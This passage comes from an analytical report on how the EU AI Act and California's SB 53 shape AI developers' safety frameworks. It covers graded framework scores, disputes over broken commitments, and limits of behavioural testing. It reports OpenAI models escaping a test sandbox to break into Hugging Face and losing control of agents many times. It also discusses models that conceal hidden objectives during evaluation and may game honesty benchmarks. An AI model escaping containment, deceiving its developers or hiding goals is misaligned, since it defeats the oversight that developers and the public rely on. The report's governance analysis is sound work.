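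Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began, so they provide little evidence of its effects. A company may also blame a law when a product isn't ready, or to put pressure on lawmakers. Withholding a product from Europe spares Europeans its risks and denies them its benefits, but it doesn't make the product safer elsewhere.

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, provides a better example of a safeguard applied only in some countries. In January 2026, after users had Grok produce sexualised images of real people, X said it would block the generation of images of real people in underwear or bikinis in countries where this is illegal. People in countries without such a law got less protection from the same model. The block was a filter on a finished model, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply that kind of measure only where they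 must.

X said a second limit, on editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, applied to all users. The scandal was international, so the company had to repair its reputation everywhere. Frankenreiter suspected a similar motive when Facebook announced its worldwide privacy policy during the Cambridge Analytica affair.

In the Grok case, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than under the AI Act. The AI Act's ban on nudification came 11 months later. A ban regulates conduct directly, but a company can still comply by blocking a function only for European users. It is too early to say how many companies will do so.

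### Changes that reached everyone

Labels on AI-generated content are a likely candidate for worldwide use. Since August 2026 the Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate voluntary code on such labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

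One signatory, OpenAI, marks its content with "content credentials" (a signed record of how a file was made) and an invisible watermark called SynthID. It has reportedly extended these marks to audio. But OpenAI began adding content credentials to images in early 2024, before the Act became law, so European rules may have sped up the work rather than caused it. A list of signatories also doesn't show whether a company marks its content outside the EU as well as inside it.

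Protection against theft is more promising. A developer usually can't guard its model well for European customers and badly for American ones, because thieves who copy the model from a server in one country can use it anywhere. If a developer improves its security because of the AI Office's questions, Americans benefit even though nobody chose to extend a European rule to them. They also benefit if a safety test leads a developer to retrain a model it offers in both places. So far there is little public evidence of either change, and none that would separate the AI Office's influence from that of the break-ins.

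### The study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure whether companies carry out the kind of monitoring the Act requires. They selected 480 incidents dated 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, and excluded scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. A program then searched the reports for words suggesting that the company had monitored its system, reported the incident or taken other steps that the rules describe.

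Researchers found no evidence of the Act's post-release monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents they reviewed, about 370 cases, and classed these as non-compliant. This figure does not measure how many companies broke the law, because the monitoring duty covers only high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027. Many of the incidents also happened before the Act existed, and some of the companies may have had no business in Europe.

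The reports are also a poor source of evidence about monitoring. A journalist who writes about a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to describe how its maker checks error logs. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that a practice may exist without being publicly reported, and they have a separate category for insufficient evidence. But they used it very differently for different laws. For the GDPR, they placed 92.2% of the relevant incidents in that category and called only 4.1% non-compliant. Much of the apparent contrast between the two laws therefore comes from how the study classified incidents with missing records.

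Their most striking result has a further problem.

| Who discovered the incident | Number of incidents | Classed as at least partly meeting the monitoring duty |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own monitoring | 24 | 87.5% |
| Journalists, users, regulators and others | 456 | 5.3% |

Mumtaz and colleagues see this as a sign that internal monitoring improves compliance, but they warn that there are only 24 cases, which may come from unusually well-run companies. However, the program counted how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so a company that found its own fault was likely to be credited with monitoring for that reason alone. The gap of more than 16 to one therefore mostly results from how the program identified monitoring.

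The database also omits companies that found a fault early and fixed it before anyone was hurt, because there was no accident to report. A screening-tool vendor that noticed falling interview rates for women and repaired the model in a week would probably not appear among the 480 incidents, but a competitor that ignored the same problem until a newspaper exposed it would.

The study is more useful for showing what companies did once a failure was public. In 57.5% of the incidents, the program found signs that somebody had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. The exact share is uncertain because these are also keyword matches, but reporters are much more likely to mention a product's withdrawal than routine monitoring.

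## Graded assessments of AI developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is the main document that both the Code of Practice and SB 53 require from a developer. Outsiders have graded these frameworks in detail, and their grades show how much companies have promised. Comparing older frameworks with newer ones shows what the laws added.

### What the two sets of rules require

The two sets of rules overlap heavily, but METR's comparison, updated in July 2026, shows some important differences.

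| | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks the framework must cover | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, AI that evades control or commits cyberattacks and other serious crimes by itself |
| Scale of harm | "Significant impact" | More than 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Levels of risk | Measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached | The developer describes its own thresholds |
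| Who can read the framework | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Outside evaluators | Expected for most new models | The developer reports how far it used them |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

The Code requires more of a safety framework than SB 53 does, but SB 53 requires developers to publish theirs. Under the Code, a developer has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. A company that followed the stricter rule on each point would publish a framework with measurable tiers for all the risks on the European list.

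Fines in Europe and California differ greatly. Europe can fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million. California enforces a company's own promises, so a company with an ambitious framework risks more fines than one with a modest framework.

### Which way the influence ran

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and argues that they evolved together. The overlap could look like the Brussels Effect because the Code was already in use when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Most of the state bills take their threshold for computing power from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark. The same few companies and experts advised lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported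 an earlier California bill and then chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks.

Companies' own policies came before any of these laws. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Legislators dropped much of what would have gone beyond those practices. California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators took a ban on releasing high-risk models out of the RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

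The dates support CSIS's account, although CSIS has a reason to play down European influence because it wants to persuade an American administration that dislikes EU-style rules. CSIS also cites a 2025 paper by Stelling, Yang and colleagues. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found a great deal of alignment between companies' existing policies and the Code.

Convergence is harder to demonstrate if a developer already applied its framework to all its models before any law required one, because continuing to do so is no evidence that strict rules changed its behaviour. Better evidence would be something companies added after the laws came in, or a promise they kept only because of those laws.

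Companies continue to shape the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' law into federal law. AI companies' procedures helped shape the law itself, whereas in Edelman's account companies' procedures shaped how courts read a law.

### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It includes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so others can check them.

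Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. To see whether higher scores were realistic, the researchers also calculated that a company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall.

| Part of the framework | Median company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
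| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most on governance, where they can borrow arrangements that other industries have used for decades. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis is harder to improve, since even the companies' best practices combined earn only 39%, perhaps because the necessary methods don't exist yet.

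Many of the commitments were also vague. Companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Such wording leaves California's officials little to enforce, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

The study graded written commitments, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure how safe the company is compared with an airline. The researchers warn that practice may differ from the commitments. They also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore raise its score quickly by adding sentences, while one that ran excellent tests without describing them would score badly. Scores for documents can't establish SaferAI's conclusion, quoted by CSIS, that companies have "weak to very weak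 risk management practices".

The scores predate SB 53's entry into force, so they are most useful as a baseline.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

For the Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and on a survey that five of the companies answered. The index's section on frameworks uses the same four headings as SaferAI's study, but the scales differ too much for a direct comparison.

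| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

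The last column is meant to cover the tests that companies have carried out, rather than those they have promised. Each company's grade there is within one step of its framework grade, so companies with better documents also seem to do more testing. But the same panel awarded both grades, and it learned about the tests largely from the companies' own reports, so its general opinion of a company may have influenced both.

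Tests by outsiders provide some independent support. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up under the same conditions in which Google's and xAI's failed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a similar index, which scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Both test the models directly but cover only some of the risks in a framework.

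Four of the eight companies in the previous edition received a lower overall grade in the latest one, and only Meta improved. SB 53 took effect between the two editions, and the grades show no sign that it raised standards quickly. The lower grades may not mean that it lowered standards either, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, that could easily lower a grade.

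The panel also found that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It saw a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between leaders' reassuring statements and the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This gap is a good reason to distrust public statements, but it is weaker evidence on whether the companies' engineers ran the tests their frameworks call for.

Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU and signed the Code. Signing is one of the index's indicators, so Mistral could earn credit just for that. Meta refused to sign but finished well ahead of Mistral and of xAI, which had signed the chapter on safety.

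The index criticises Mistral for not publishing a full framework, for weak results on safety benchmarks and for leaders who play down severe risks. The Code's rules may partly explain the missing framework, though not the benchmark results. A developer covered by the safety chapter has to send its framework to the AI Office but often doesn't have to publish it, so Mistral could have one that the panel never saw.

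Z.ai and Alibaba have no published framework, and the index attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Yet DeepSeek, which operates under the same regulation, received an F for its framework. All of these grades are judgments, and the panel's individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much its members disagreed.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its priorities influence what it measures. One of the six areas is existential safety, where no company scored above D+, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A reader who cares mainly about biased hiring tools might weight the evidence very differently.

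### OpenAI's framework for both laws

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says serves as both its framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. OpenAI (2026) describes its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and as going beyond the law in places.

The new document covers more risks than the Preparedness Framework, for which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The 2026 document adds nuclear and radiological weapons, a broader category for loss of control, and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. Only the Code requires coverage of harmful manipulation, so an EU rule has added a subject to a document that is also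 used for California.

So far OpenAI has written little under the new heading. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers, although the Code asks for measurable ones. The fuller European version may contain more. OpenAI also argues that monitoring use after release works better against influence campaigns than testing a model beforehand. This is plausible, since a campaign depends on what many accounts do together, but it leaves outsiders with no standard for judging the result.

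Some of the promises apply only in Europe. OpenAI promises to draw up a corrective plan if it finds that it has failed to follow the Code, but it makes no matching promise about SB 53. Pinterest's privacy policy similarly used one text for everyone but gave some rights only to Europeans. The difference probably matters less here, because any repair to a shared model also reaches users outside Europe.

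OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model while its remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". SB 53 makes this promise enforceable in principle, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable and relies partly on "holistic judgment" to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document, as Edelman's theory would predict, but safety staff can propose them. The company has promised to publish its reasons for important changes within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that with earlier frameworks, outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had adapted a commitment or weakened it, and published reasons would help with this.

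### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic also separates what the law requires from what it promises voluntarily. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the company's Frontier Compliance Framework two weeks before the act, SB 53, took effect. The older Responsible Scaling Policy stayed in force as a voluntary policy, which Anthropic says it wants to reflect best practice even where this differs from what regulators require.

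In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such commitments, criticizes Anthropic's compliance framework as "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy. The framework defines levels of risk but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. On this reading, Anthropic put its detailed commitments where the state could not enforce them and gave the state a document that is easy to obey.

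Both explanations may be correct. A company that wants to experiment with ambitious goals has good reason to keep them out of a document that could get it fined. But the enforceable document then contains little detail, because the company makes its detailed promises elsewhere, where they aren't enforced.

A thin framework also takes little effort to produce. METR (2025) offers a free template, based mainly on the Code, with headings and example wording that a developer can adapt. The template helps both small teams that want to do the work properly and companies that only want the document.

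### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy and dropped its best-known promise. It had promised to pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new versions.

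| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an exception if competitors go ahead without similar safeguards | No pledge to pause |
| Protecting models from theft by governments | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in use | In place | Still in place |
| Public reporting | Reports on new models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

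Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, politicians had become less interested in regulating AI safety, and one company alone might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards.

Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. The old policy, Karnofsky said, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. But the company's testers were its own staff and, like Gujarat's auditors, had a reason to report good results.

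The change drew strong criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers spoke of a "moving goalpost" and called on Anthropic to restore the pledge. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges.

Defenders reply that the promise was never as firm as it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he concedes that readers could easily think it was binding. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise a company won't keep. They still worry that other developers will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

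The new reports help outsiders, but Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress. Losing the pledge matters even if a pause was unlikely, because breaking it would have embarrassed the company. Disclosing a high risk in a report and explaining why the release went ahead will probably cause the company much less trouble.

SB 53 did nothing to prevent the change, because the pledge was not in Anthropic's compliance framework. In December 2025 Anthropic had argued that the law would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly", and it was open about the change two months later. Even when a promise is in the framework, a company can amend the framework before the promise becomes inconvenient, since the law can punish a developer for breaking a promise but doesn't require the developer to keep making it.

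Williams and Freund observe that the new voluntary policy no longer covers nuclear and radiological risks or mentions cyberattacks. The compliance framework still covers all of these because SB 53 requires it to. A legal minimum can therefore be broader than a leading company's voluntary policy, even if it is less detailed.

Anthropic has since revised the voluntary policy several times, reaching version 3.4 in July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the April updates, it clarified that it remains free to pause and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. In June, Anthropic asked for laws letting governments block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That request is at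 least consistent with its claim that no company can realistically stop alone.

### Whistleblowers and internal use

Besides frameworks, the laws require whistleblower measures that might help reveal gaps between a company's documents and its conduct. SB 53 requires developers to let risk staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and it protects employees who report violations to the authorities. Signatories of the Code must tell their workers about their whistleblower policy every year.

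In March, Anthropic (2026) published an updated policy against retaliation, with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something breaks the company's rules. The timing suggests that SB 53 may have played a part, but the policy deals with violations of the voluntary framework, and Anthropic says it updated the text to match the framework's new version.

These protections also depend on where people work. SB 53 covers employees based in California, and an EU directive covers those whose contracts fall under EU law. A safety tester in another country has to rely on local law or on the company choosing to apply one policy everywhere. Extending such a policy costs little and could benefit users in every country, because a single report from California or Dublin may expose a fault in a model used worldwide.

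SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public doesn't see. Anthropic's new risk reports are public and cover some internal models too, and Williams and Freund think the reports' content is broadly consistent with California's rules and the Code. A company that has to gather such information for regulators can publish part of it with little extra work, although Anthropic has not said that this is why it published the reports.

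### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

A developer that writes an excellent framework and follows it completely could still be wrong about its model, because most of its evidence would come from giving the model tasks and watching what it does.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests support some claims much better than others. A test can show that a model is able to help design a dangerous virus if the model does so for a tester. Tests can also show that bias is within certain limits, so the vendor of a résumé screener can use them to support a claim about error rates for men and women. But they cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

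Some simple arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a harmless model always passes the test. The chance that a model which has passed is hiding something is

0.05 × p ÷ (0.05 × p + 0.95)

where p is the chance that a model with a hidden objective passes. If such a model always recognises the test and behaves well, p is 1 and the answer is still 5%, however many times the developer repeats the test. If half of such models give themselves away, the answer falls to about 2.6%. Everything depends on p, which nobody knows.

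The highest tier for loss of control in OpenAI's framework describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. A developer that relied only on monitoring might therefore place such a model in a lower tier. OpenAI partly allows for this uncertainty by treating test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and it says it has sometimes assumed a model had crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

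Researchers can also look for deception in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors trained on this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive. A detector that works in arranged scenarios may also miss kinds of deception that those scenarios didn't include.

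Outside evaluators would also need access to the model's internal workings, which they rarely get. The Code partly addresses this by calling for adequate access, which may include a model's internal activity where security allows. It also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. SB 53 lets the developer decide what access to give.

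## Case reports: AI developers' written commitments put to the test

Grades for safety frameworks measure what developers have promised. A promise is tested only when keeping it would cost money or delay a product, and a handful of such cases have become public since 2025. Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, the group Gallagher writes for. Because it looks for violations and argues for stricter rules, each company's admissions about its own conduct are better evidence than the accusations.

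### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do serious damage by hacking. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

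In its defence, OpenAI said the framework required these safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Gallagher points out that OpenAI conceded in the same report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

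The two sides therefore mostly agree about what OpenAI did but disagree about what it had promised. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two other critics, reached the same conclusion. These critics all favour stronger safety rules, but the timing of OpenAI's clarification weakens its position even if its reading is right. It published the clarification with the model, just when the other reading would have required more work. If OpenAI had amended the framework a month earlier, it could have released the same model with the same safeguards and nobody could have accused it of a breach.

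OpenAI's reading also depends on a fact that outsiders can't check. The company says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project replies that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI wrote in the safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", so the framework's "high" rating seems to have triggered some measures, though not the disputed ones. Customers everywhere got the same model, so any protection it lacked was missing in Europe as well as in the United States.

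### Google's older test results

Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

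According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson added that further evaluations had shown Deep Think was safe enough to release. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published separate documentation for it. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that the public had used a model Google had not announced for seven days.

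That inference may be wrong, because a model can score much higher when it has more time to reason. But Google's promise depends on performance, and a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial, whichever model produced it. Google's better defence is that it ran the extra evaluations. In the sentence the Midas Project quotes, Google promises to evaluate but doesn't mention publishing the results. If the spokesperson was right, Google kept its promise but gave users no way of knowing it had. No regulator has publicly ruled on this.

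### xAI's honesty limit

xAI set itself an unusually clear rule in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

A coding model has fewer occasions to mislead people about the world, but Gallagher argues that the limit was meant to prevent a loss of control, and that this risk is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. Unless the framework already contained an exemption for such models, xAI made one when it needed it. California could not have punished this, because SB 53 took effect four months later. If xAI wanted to do the same today, it could avoid a fine by first writing the exemption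 into its framework.

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. The limit may have worked as intended, with xAI improving the model until it was honest enough to release. Or xAI may have trained the model to do well on this particular benchmark, which would tell users little about its honesty elsewhere.

The precise number made xAI's case easy to judge. xAI had to admit that it was making an exception, whereas OpenAI could argue about the meaning of a sentence. This somewhat supports the idea that specific promises are more useful than vague ones, although xAI still released the model.

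### The missing risk tiers

A later complaint against OpenAI concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) explains that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning it risk tiers. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, its safety reports on these models contained no tiers and no sections matching the four categories.

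OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that had just become prominent after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The missing tiers are the Midas Project's strongest complaint, because anyone can check whether a safety report contains one. OpenAI could still answer that it assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them.

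### What California has done

In February a representative of California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex. By early December 2026 the state had not announced any fines under SB 53 over these complaints. It may have rejected them or still be investigating.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation gives a large developer little reason to delay a release. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $385 million a week. Losing 1% of that to a one-week delay would cost it about $3.8 million, nearly four times the maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity or an official finding that it had broken the law could cost a developer much more, but California has made no such finding so far.

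After the break-in, Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and demanded information from OpenAI at the end of that month. It sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The state also says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

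SB 53 was written to punish developers that break their own policies, provided those policies are in their frameworks. But the front page of the complaint instead names California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that other laws forbid, so the case could still involve SB 53. The state probably used the older laws partly because it wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, which a fine of $1 million would be unlikely to achieve.

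OpenAI's public assurances are central to California's case. The state says the company misled customers and the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. If the court agrees, California will have a legal claim based on those statements that doesn't depend on any AI law.

Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This is partly true, since Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. The state took its figure of 80 from OpenAI's own admission, so other developers may conclude that admitting less is safer. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its demands mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The court has not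 yet ruled on these claims.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test, but that the break-in didn't qualify. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) summarises the law's four kinds of incident.

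| What a developer must report | Why the break-in seems to fall outside |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model that leads to death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage) | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
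| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls and greatly increases catastrophic risk | Exemption for testing |

The state could argue that the exemption in the last row doesn't apply. The law's wording exempts only an evaluation designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. Regulatory Oversight, however, describes the exemption as covering deception during testing, and KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Even if the exemption doesn't apply, the state would still have to show that the models had deceived the company and greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

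The exemption has a sensible purpose. Developers test models by provoking bad behaviour, and they would have a reason to test less if they had to report every lie a model told in a test. The lawmakers seem to have assumed that a test can't hurt anyone outside the company. That assumption is hard to defend after July, and a better rule might exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the developer's own systems.

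Even a qualifying incident would not necessarily become public. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the developer sends the state a short, plain description of the incident, along with why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials may pass the report to other parts of government, but they must first consider trade secrets and security. The state's first annual summary, with names removed, is due from January 2027 (ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*), so there is no official count yet.

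The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still considers it strong. He added that the work isn't finished, because AI keeps changing. He also said he had needed a bill the governor would sign. The governor had vetoed his earlier, stricter bill.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In 2025 OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, warning the governor that compliance would burden small companies. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter security requirements throughout development.

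These changes would bring SB 53 closer to addressing the kind of failure that occurred in July. They would also suit OpenAI, which said its own new protections had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that already has to pay for a safeguard gains if its competitors must pay for it too. Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could become a "moat" that protects established developers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary.

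For now, the rules would give large developers fairly little protection from smaller competitors, because most of SB 53's duties apply only to the largest developers. Kimura's concern would become more serious if lawmakers extended the duties to smaller companies. OpenAI's request is weak evidence of its conduct, since asking for a rule requires almost no sacrifice. The delays OpenAI describes would be better evidence if outsiders could confirm them.

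### METR's check of Anthropic's risk report

METR was able to compare a developer's public report with the company's internal data, whereas outsiders usually have only public documents to compare.

Under its voluntary safety policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. One is that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of what it is producing. In its August 2026 report, covering the period up to 15 July, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR read both the published report and a longer private version.

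| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private version | Just below 2, but possibly above it |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's own assessment, October 2026 | About 2, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic estimated how much faster its research went with AI than it would have gone without it, while METR compared how fast the models were improving with how fast they had improved before.

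In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions of the report. In the private one, Anthropic wrote that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

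Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it was misleading, because "not yet" implied that a change was still to come, when Anthropic's own staff thought it might already have happened. No one who graded the public report could have noticed this, because Anthropic stated that doubt only in the private version.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team studied data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent real research. METR therefore has better grounds for saying that Anthropic expressed too little doubt than that it got the number wrong.

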